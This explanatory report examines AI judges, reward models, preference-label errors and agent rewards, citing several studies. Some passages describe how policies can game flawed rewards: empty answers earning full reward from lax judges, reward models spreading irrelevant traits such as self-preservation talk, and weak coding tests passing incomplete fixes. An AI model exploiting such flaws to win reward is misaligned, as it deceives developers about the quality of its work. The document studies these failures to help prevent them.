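A judge that gets a problem wrong might accept the same wrong answer from anyone, because it makes the same mistake when judging as when answering. Accepting its own wrong answer is therefore not enough to show favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) instead defines self-preference as how much more often a judge favours its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from another model of similar ability.

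Studies that control for quality tend to find that judges' bias towards their own model or model family is small or mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes two experiments. In one, which used pairs of equal quality, 8 of 20 judges favoured their own answers and 9 were biased against them. In the other, judges favoured other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges raised their own family's win rate by 3.8 and 2.6 points relative to other judges, while a third lowered it by 2.8. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect distinguishable from chance, and neither did Prasad and colleagues.

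Hiding models' names doesn't always stop AI judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), however, self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had produced what. These judges scored selections instead of written text, so they had no writing style to favour. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to anything marked as their own and lower scores to anything marked as another's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding names therefore prevents bias caused by the name, but judges can still favour qualities of the text itself.

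*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges graded one rubric criterion at a time. On two benchmarks, the bias grew with the length of the answer, perhaps because long answers are harder to check. Using a judge from an unrelated model family is a better precaution than using a rubric. It matters most when a dataset mixes outputs from several models, because a bonus for one family then teaches the policy to imitate that family. Within a GRPO group, all attempts come from the same policy, so an equal bonus for each cancels out, but the effect of a judge overlooking mistakes it would make itself does not.

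### Two small validations

BAITBENCH shows how much agreement between AI judges can differ from their agreement with people. Its two judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, with a kappa of 0.87, partly because both had strong evidence, including each agent's score on hidden data that lacked the shortcut. On the task with no pattern to learn, where this evidence was less clear, kappa fell to 0.52.

Prasad and colleagues also collected 31 human labels, deliberately choosing difficult runs, especially those on which the judges disagreed. After they removed unclear cases, each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 runs. The judges agreed with each other on 23 runs, and their shared verdict matched the human label on 18. They disagreed on only two runs, with each judge right on one, so the sample contains very little information about disagreements between judges. It does show that two judges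 from different companies can agree with each other and contradict a person, as they did on five runs.

The audit can't show how accurate the judges were overall. Even for difficult runs, 19 correct out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 57% to 89%. Overall accuracy also depends on how many runs are difficult. If the judges are right on 76% of difficult runs and 99% of easy ones, their overall accuracy is 97% when a tenth of all runs are difficult and 87.5% when half are. Prasad and colleagues therefore call the exercise an audit of disagreements, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

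*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked an AI judge, Qwen3-235B, that supplied rewards while training an agent to search for and call software tools. On 100 trajectories with human labels, the judge agreed with the labels 89% of the time on whether the answer fully completed the task, 83% on whether the tool results supported the answer's claims, and 81% on whether those results contained enough evidence. With 100 trajectories, the 81% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

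The highest reward requires a yes on all three questions, so errors accumulate. If the errors are independent, all three verdicts are right on 0.89 × 0.83 × 0.81 = 60% of trajectories. The true share could be from 53% to 81%, depending on how the errors overlap. The reward is right somewhat more often than all three verdicts are, because several combinations of verdicts give the same reward.

Yue and colleagues also don't separate false positives from false negatives. Suppose 80 of the 100 answers made only supported claims and 20 did not. The judge could have made its 17 errors on this question by accepting 17 of the 20 bad answers or by rejecting 17 of the 80 good ones. Accuracy is 83% either way, but in the first case the reward would do little to discourage the policy from making things up. Yue and colleagues conclude that their judge provides a reliable reward. The figures show that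 its verdicts carry information, but to establish that it is reliable in training, they would need to measure both error rates on attempts from the policy as it trains.

### Why a panel helps less than expected

A vote among AI judges, like one among labellers, can't correct mistakes they all make. Suppose each judge picks the better of two answers 80% of the time. In one case, the judges' errors are independent. In the other, all the judges are wrong on the same 10% of pairs, and their remaining errors are independent.

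| | Independent errors | Shared errors on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Majority of nine is wrong | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Unanimous verdict of three is right | 98.5% | 86% |
| Unanimous verdict of nine is right | over 99.9% | 76% |

When AI judges sometimes all get the same pair wrong, a unanimous verdict from nine judges is less trustworthy than one from three. On other pairs, at least one of the nine is likely to make a mistake and break the unanimity, so shared errors make up a larger fraction of the unanimous verdicts than they would with three judges.

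Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a panel of $k$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here it was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. However many more judges with the same correlation one adds, the result can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. People shared errors too, but less, and the corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time.

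The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The comparison slightly favors the single judge, because Kohli could identify the best one only by using the correct answers, and the best judge differed between the first two datasets. The average judge on the first dataset was right about 67.5% of the time, so a developer who doesn't know which judge is best still gains something from a panel, although labeling a few hundred examples to find out may be cheaper.

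A panel sometimes outperforms every one of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations did so even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones, and that using different families or prompts did not eliminate their shared errors. It also warns against treating every vote as a separate observation. Ten judges rating 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes but only 100 separate observations, and a statistical test that ignores this will understate the uncertainty.

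### Judges that accept empty answers

Some AI judges accept empty answers that a person would reject at once, such as a blank reply, a single punctuation mark, or an opening phrase that introduces a solution without giving one. These judges can still score well on benchmarks, because benchmarks mostly contain real attempts to answer.

A judge's average accuracy weights each kind of error by how often it occurs in the test set, but training can change how often it occurs. Suppose a test set of 1,000 answers includes two blank ones. A judge that accepts both loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and it would lose nothing if the set had no blank answers. But a policy that submitted only blank answers to this judge would receive full reward. Developers should therefore add empty, irrelevant and nonsensical answers to the test set and report separately how many the judge accepts, which should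 be close to zero whatever its overall accuracy.

### Can AI labels replace human ones?

Lee and colleagues made the best-known direct comparison of AI and human labels in 2023. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training on AI labels could match training on human labels for summaries and dialogue, at a much lower cost. Lee's team still needed human labels to choose the judge's prompt, and the outputs were short texts that a reader could assess quickly, so the result is weak evidence about how well AI can judge an agent's work over dozens of steps.

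Later research has moved towards combining human and AI labels. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Xia and colleagues that uses many cheap but biased AI labels with a few good human ones, and has mathematical guarantees about recovering human preferences. The human labels show how the AI labels are biased, which more labels from the same AI judge can't do.

The case for replacing human labellers with AI judges is strongest when there is a correct answer. On JudgeBench, the best models matched the reference labels about 96% of the time, but GPT-4o matched only 67%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments accepted many wrong answers when they had only a few minutes to check. An AI judge with the source material may well be better than a hurried labeller, but it still needs to be tested on answers that somebody has verified.

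For everyday preferences, such as which summary reads better, AI labels are a reasonable substitute for human ones if the developer wants the average taste and has checked for biases. The main objection is that a judge's odd preference affects every label, whereas a human labeller's affects only a few hundred. AI judges are harder to trust on specialist advice. In the medical study, every judge favoured its own answer, which suggests that its verdicts partly reflect how it would have answered. A labeller without medical training couldn't correct those verdicts.

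When people disagree about values, an AI judge can apply a written rule more consistently than a crowd can, but it can't replace asking people for their views. Kohli cites earlier work showing that individual language models don't reproduce the split in human opinion on a question, and that AI judges are poorly calibrated where annotators disagree. For example, a developer who wants to know what share of people find a joke degrading has to survey people.

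Kohli describes a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a judge evaluating a model at least as capable as itself can't reduce the amount of ground-truth data needed by more than half, even with the best correction for bias. An evaluation that would take 1,000 trusted labels without a judge would still take at least 500 with one. A company testing its strongest model usually has no stronger judge available, so this limit applies to it more than to a company that trains a small model with a large one as the judge.

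## How do labels become a reward model, and what do their errors do to it?

A reward model learns from labels that record only which of two outputs was preferred, but it has to score outputs that nobody has compared. Developers often build one by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that produces a single score, then training the whole network on the labels, as Liu and colleagues describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

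### From choices to scores

The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every output a positive strength. The odds that people prefer output A to output B are the ratio of the two strengths, so an output three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B).$$

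Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It turns a reward gap of 0 into a probability of 50% and a gap of 2 into 88%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a prompt $x$ with chosen output $y_w$ and rejected output $y_l$, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Training on a pair raises the chosen output's score relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the chosen score minus the rejected score. This factor is 0.05 if the model already scores the chosen output 3 points higher, and 0.95 if it scores that output 3 points lower. Larger updates for pairs the model gets wrong speed up learning when the label is right, but they also mean that a wrong label has the most effect when it contradicts what the model has learned from the rest of the data.

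The loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs' scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the amount added could differ for every prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better, and two terrible outputs can get the same scores as two excellent ones. GRPO can still use these scores because it compares attempts at the same task, but they are less reliable for discarding every output below a fixed score.

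A single hard label doesn't specify how far apart the two responses' scores should be, so repeated passes over the data let the model memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. Developers have therefore usually stopped after one pass. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, found that stopping there can be too cautious. In one of their tests, a second pass raised the benchmark score from 60.0 to 63.5, but at a higher learning rate it lowered the score from 55.6 to 52.9.

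### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The odds are 3 to 1, so with enough labels the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln 3, or about 1.10. If a fault in the labelling software then flips 20% of the labels at random, A wins 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65% of the recorded comparisons. A still scores higher, but the gap falls to ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62.

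| True preference for A | True gap | Recorded preference after 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 80% | 1.39 |

If flips are equally likely for every pair and affect fewer than half of the labels, they can't reverse the order of two responses, but they make it harder to detect. Establishing that A is better takes roughly three times as many labels when 65% of them favor A as when 75% do. Flips also compress large reward gaps to at most 1.39, even between a program that runs and one that crashes. Smaller gaps weaken the reward relative to the KL penalty, so training changes the policy less.

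### Systematic errors can reverse the order

Suppose instead that a short answer would beat a long one in 60% of comparisons on content alone. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward gap of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. But the labellers also pick the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, which adds ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 to the longer answer's reward. The learned gap is 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, so the short answer wins only 39% of comparisons and gets the lower reward, even though its content is better.

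When labellers share a bias, collecting more labels from them reinforces the wrong ranking instead of correcting it. The reward model reproduces their preferences accurately, so testing it on more labels from the same people does not reveal the error.

Some systematic errors come from the language model a reward model is built on, not from the labels. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given language model, or on a close relative, ranked that model's answers slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

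### One reward for people who want different things

When people disagree about what they want, a pair of outputs may have no single right order, but the reward model still has to score both. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions they followed. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an output wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, so it describes real training only approximately.

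The Borda count can produce odd results. Take three replies to the tenant who wants to complain to a landlord: a firm letter, a polite letter and a list of questions. Suppose 60% of people rank them in that order, while 40% put the polite letter first, the questions second and the firm letter last. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward for the questions set to 0, gives:

| Reply | Wins against firm letter | Wins against polite letter | Wins against questions | Average | Reward |
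|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm letter | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Polite letter | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Questions | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The polite letter gets the highest reward even though 60% of people prefer the firm one. If the developer had left out the questions, the firm letter's reward would have been 0.41 higher than the polite letter's. So the order of two replies can depend on which other replies were in the dataset.

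This also gives labellers a reason to misreport. If the 60% claimed to prefer the questions to the polite letter, the polite letter's average would fall to 40% and the firm letter would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known of this weakness in the Borda count.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from mostly well-off users, who would rather not read about grants for poor students. Say 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants, and 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning them adds 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels go against it, so the reward model scores mentioning them 1.39 lower than leaving them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit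 from comparisons alone. They don't regard this as wholly bad, since a system that gave the most weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous. The learned order does match the order by average benefit when differences between people act like the same random noise on every output.

The researchers propose predicting a range of rewards for each output instead of one number. They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt (a request written to get around a model's safety training) above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data did so for 25.1% of the prompts. A model that predicted ranges did no better when the researchers used the average of the range, at 32.1%, but the rate fell to 13.4% when they used the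 bottom. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The test shows better scoring of known jailbreaks, but the researchers did not train policies on these rewards, so it does not show what a policy would learn from them.

### Traits that travel with good answers

A label also doesn't record why the labeller preferred an output. If the better answers in a dataset happen to share an irrelevant trait, the reward model can't distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for that trait.

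In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a policy whose good answers tended to contain a particular word and whose poor answers did not. They then had GPT-4.1 rank its outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When twenty people judged answers to 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

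When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer with the word higher in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning on this reward, with a very light KL penalty, raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%.

Nine other traits, including brand promotion, sexism and talk of self-preservation, also became more common when the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Selection did not make the word more common in a variant where answers with and without it were equally good. In a variant where answers with the word were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised the share of answers containing it from 11% to 33%.

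The word spread both because the reward model wrongly favored it and because the policy's answers containing it were better, and these two causes need different fixes. When Hahm and colleagues used four outside reward models that had no preference for the word, selection still made it more common, because a reward model that judged quality correctly still picked the better answers. To isolate the effect of the faulty reward model, they used it to train two ordinary policies in which the word had no link to quality. The word's share rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. The reward model's error was therefore enough to make the word more common, but the word reached nearly all answers only when the policy also linked it to quality.

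The original policy was an extreme case, because its poor answers were deliberately unhelpful and harmful. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the problem arises in normal training. Milder versions seem plausible, for example if a model's most careful answers are also its most heavily formatted ones.

### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on a fact about the KL-penalised objective from the opening section. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy satisfies

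$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the output. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss because only reward differences count. Substituting the rest leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

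DPO training raises the probability of chosen outputs, relative to the reference model, and lowers that of rejected ones. It takes less compute than PPO because it doesn't sample from the policy. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the two methods scored almost the same across nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, DPO reached 60.3 and the best PPO run reached 60.7.

DPO does not protect against bad labels. It uses the same formula, so the same errors affect the policy directly, and developers have no separate reward model to test first. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, DPO also raised the word's share to nearly 100%.

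### Correcting for unreliable labels

The simplest correction is to use soft labels, which can come from human votes or an AI judge's probabilities. If three of five people prefer A, the developer trains the reward model to give A a 0.60 probability of being preferred, instead of treating the vote as unanimous. The large gain from soft labels in *Constitutional AI* came with an AI judge, so it is weaker evidence for soft labels based on human votes. Soft labels also require several judgments per pair or a judge with meaningful probabilities, and they don't correct a bias that the judges share.

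A developer with only one label per pair can instead build the errors into the loss. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped, the chance that a label favours A is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

In the earlier example, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.20 turns the recorded 65% back into 75% and restores the gap of 1.10. This loss also reduces the influence of labels that look wrong: when the model scores the chosen output 3 points below the rejected one, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.12. But the developer has to know the error rate, because assuming 30% instead of 20% would inflate the gap to 1.95. The correction also assumes that labels are flipped at random, so the long answer in the other example would still score higher.

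Labeller weighting gives more weight to the votes of people who make fewer errors. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each labeller's reliability without known answers. Its method infers the likely true preference for each pair from the votes, measures how often each labeller matches those preferences, then infers the preferences again with more weight on the reliable labellers, repeating until the estimates settle. The weights can overturn a majority. If the options are equally common and errors are independent, one labeller who is right 80% of the time outweighs three who are each right 60% of the time, because the log-odds of the first being right, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, are greater than the other three's combined log-odds, 3 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.22.

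The method drops pairs it judges to be ties and gives contested pairs less weight in training. Huang and colleagues tested it on two models and two datasets, measuring win rates against older versions of GPT-4. With DPO and a related method, IPO, it changed win rates by −1.1 to +3.0 points. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, it raised them by 0.7 to 20 points. The 20-point gain took one model from 6.1% to 26.1%, but that model had scored 36.9% before any preference training, so training with the method still made it worse, though by less than training without it.

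Part of the benefit may come from dropping doubtful pairs. On one dataset the method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting. Removing the pairs labellers felt least confident about raised one win rate from 43.7% to 45.2%, and the full method reached 46.6%. Huang and colleagues' results also can't rule out the risk that labellers with consistent minority views lose influence, since the method assumes each pair has an underlying true preference and may mistake their disagreement for carelessness.

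In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give pairs more weight in training when their answers are more reliable, instead of weighting them by the reliability of the labellers. Their method samples several answers to a prompt and treats an answer as more reliable if it recurs often or resembles the most common one, with cut-offs set using 100 calibration examples. Across three models and three datasets, this improved on ordinary PPO and DPO by 0.31 to 1.62 points on a 100-point scale. In direct comparisons on summaries, the new policies beat those from plain DPO 56% to 64% of the time. Weighting pairs by the labelling model's stated confidence did worse than plain DPO. GPT-4o did the scoring and GPT-4 had helped to produce the training labels, so a bias common to both models could have gone unnoticed. The method can also treat a wrong answer as reliable if the model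 gives it often.

Averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) cancels errors peculiar to one training run, but not errors in labels that all the models learned from. Hahm and colleagues tried a related method, WARM, which averages the models' parameters instead of their scores. The trained policy won over 90% of comparisons with the starting policy, but the irrelevant word still spread to nearly all its answers. With two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, the word appeared in 59% and 67% of answers, but the policies won only 64% and 70% of comparisons.

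Recording the reasons for a choice addresses the missing "why" more directly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared a policy trained with a reward model that used written feedback to one whose reward model used only the outcome of each comparison. The first policy did 12.9% better on average across four AI judges and wrote shorter answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by contrast, training on written reasons lowered the benchmark score. The results may differ because of how each project used the text, or because of what benchmark scores measure.

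### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Training a policy is expensive, so developers would like to choose a reward model by its score on a test set. One such test set, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five areas, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the model avoids strongly favouring one right answer over the others.

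Malik and colleagues first tested the benchmark on best-of-16 selection, in which a policy writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark score correlated with performance on this task at 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
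| Same lineage, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The policy started at 54.1, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score produced almost no improvement. Without the three models trained on flipped labels, the correlation between benchmark score and training result in these figures is about −0.7. Within the first group, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made no visible difference to the policy. The benchmark was useful for spotting poor reward models but didn't identify the best one. The results may make weak reward models look better than they are, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which may come from before the policy got worse.

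The three reward models of "different lineage" were still fairly similar, because they and the policy all descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ in their later training. The study covers only one starting policy, so the size of the effect may differ for other policies.

Other comparisons also find that success on a benchmark transfers unevenly:

| Study | Measure | Relation to results |
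|---|---|---|
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) | Original RewardBench, top models | Negative correlation with training results |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) | M-RewardBench | Explains under 10% of the variation after training |
| Same study | CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness | Explains over 60% of the variation after training |
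| *ToolRM* (2025) | FC-RewardBench, for tool calls | Correlation of 0.84 with best-of-32 selection |
| *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) | Three benchmarks of personal preferences | Rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 with PPO results |
| *R-Align* (2026) | Accuracy of the reward model's choices | Weak correlation with training results |
| Same study | A score that also checks the stated reasons | Correlation of 0.947 with training results, on one dataset |

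In most of these studies, the best-performing measure is one the study itself introduces, and the tests tend to use closely related tasks. *ToolRM* is the most relevant to agents, but it tests selection, not training. The CARE result shows that a benchmark can predict training results when its content matches the intended use, so developers have a reason to build test sets from their own prompts.

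Selecting among outputs is easier for a reward model than guiding training, because the candidates come from a fixed policy. In training, the policy keeps changing, and the reward model has to score outputs unlike those in its data. Two reward models can rank every labelled pair the same way and still score these new outputs differently, which is why Lambert recommends collecting labels on-policy. Pairs from different models may also train the reward model to make distinctions that rarely matter in training, such as telling a strong model's answer from a weak one's, when it needs to separate eight similar attempts by one policy. Malik and colleagues cite a related finding by Razin and colleagues (2025) that training is affected by both a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores over the policy's own outputs. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring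 reward model and apply it to their own policy instead of downloading the finished model.

On-policy labels can also teach the reward model to favour the policy's habits. Hahm and colleagues collected fresh labels on outputs from the best policy of each round and retrained the reward model. The irrelevant word still spread quickly for three rounds. By the fifth, its spread had slowed sharply, because both outputs in most of the new pairs contained the word and the labels no longer favoured it. Answer quality also improved more slowly in that round.

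## How is feedback given to an agent that acts over many steps?

An agent's work is harder to judge than a chatbot's reply, which a judge can read in full and score. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct train from Leeds to London that arrives before noon on Friday, and to put the journey in her calendar. The agent takes 20 steps to search a railway website, compare fares, fill in forms, pay and add the calendar entry. Whether it has succeeded is clear only at the end, since clicking the wrong date spoils the attempt unless the agent notices the mistake before paying. The judge may also see less than the agent did, such as only the last screen.

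Many real tasks are long. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report attempts of 50 to 200 steps. The reward is typically 1 for completing the task and 0 for every step before that.

### One reward at the end, or one for each step

An outcome reward depends only on the result. The booking agent gets 1 if the right ticket and the calendar entry exist, and 0 otherwise. Working out which of the 20 steps deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment. Basic GRPO doesn't do this, since it gives every step in an attempt the same advantage.

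Comparing attempts already helps give some credit to the right steps. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts and two succeed, which gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. All eight attempts began by opening the railway's website. Their advantages add up to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages that step overall. Four attempts chose the right date, of which two succeeded and two failed later. On average, choosing the right date gets (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58) / 4 = +0.58, and choosing the wrong one gets −0.58. Training therefore favours the right date, even though it penalised two of the four attempts that chose it. But if both successful attempts also happened to close a cookie banner first, closing the banner gets credit too, and it takes more attempts to tell whether that step contributed to the success.

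A step reward judges each action separately. Here is how the two would treat one failed attempt:

| Steps | What the agent did | Outcome reward (advantage) | Step judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Found the timetable and filtered for direct trains | −0.58 | Good |
| 9 | Selected Saturday | −0.58 | Bad |
| 10–19 | Entered the passenger's details correctly, for the wrong train | −0.58 | Unclear |
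| 20 | Paid | −0.58 | Bad |

Step judgments keep the first eight steps from being penalized when the attempt fails. They also provide information when all eight attempts fail and outcome rewards provide none. But it isn't obvious how to score steps 10 to 19, which are competent in themselves but useless in context. The judge may also lack the information to score a step when it happens. A visit to a second website may be a detour or a sensible price check, and the judge may not be able to tell which until later.

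A step judge also has many chances to be wrong. If it is right on 95% of steps and its errors are independent, it judges every step correctly in only 36% of 20-step attempts (0.95²⁰) and 8% of 50-step attempts. To judge every step correctly in 95% of 20-step attempts, it would need to be right on 99.7% of steps.

The harm from wrong step verdicts depends on how the pipeline uses them. If it accepts a 20-step attempt only when every step passes, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of good steps, it will reject 64% of flawless attempts. If each verdict affects only its own step, the harm is much smaller, with an average of one wrong verdict per attempt. An outcome judge that is right 95% of the time gives the wrong reward to all 20 steps in one attempt out of 20, which also averages one wrongly rewarded step per attempt.

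Step rewards can also encourage activity instead of results. With a bonus of 0.05 for each step judged useful, an agent that consults the timetable 30 times gets 1.5, more than the 1 it would get for booking the ticket. Rewarding changes in estimated progress avoids this, because an agent that goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and back gets +0.2 and then −0.2, which cancel out. But the estimate has to be good, and the progress score that Kwok and colleagues proposed tended to rise during failed attempts as well.

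### Checking the final state with a program

For the train booking, a program can check the result by querying the test website's database and the calendar. The check can reject good work, for example if it requires the calendar entry to be called "Train to London" and the agent wrote "Leeds–London train". It can also accept bad work, for example if it looks only for the right ticket and the agent bought two.

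Coding benchmarks provide good evidence about both errors, because their tests resemble the ones developers use to train coding agents. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the code and a description of an issue, and its fix must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

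That review missed many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. Because OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for a model, that rate isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the audit found about 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the full set is faulty.

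In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct repair with a different function name failed before the tests could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't requested. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

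Models can still pass such tests if they have memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning contained information about this parameter from the software's release notes. A test like this would favour recall or lucky guessing over correct repairs if it were used as a training reward.

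OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found similar problems there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

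Some of these tests were too weak, so incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Models were already passing 80.3% of the benchmark's tasks. If 30% of tasks are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and weak tests probably account for many of these passes.

OpenAI explains that programmers write the tests in open-source projects to confirm one particular change, not to accept every correct solution. Training tasks taken from the same kind of project history probably share these faults, and many will get less scrutiny than a famous benchmark. If a test rejects every valid repair, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from the task. If it accepts only repairs that use a certain name, training discourages equally good repairs that use a different one.

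### AI judges of whole trajectories

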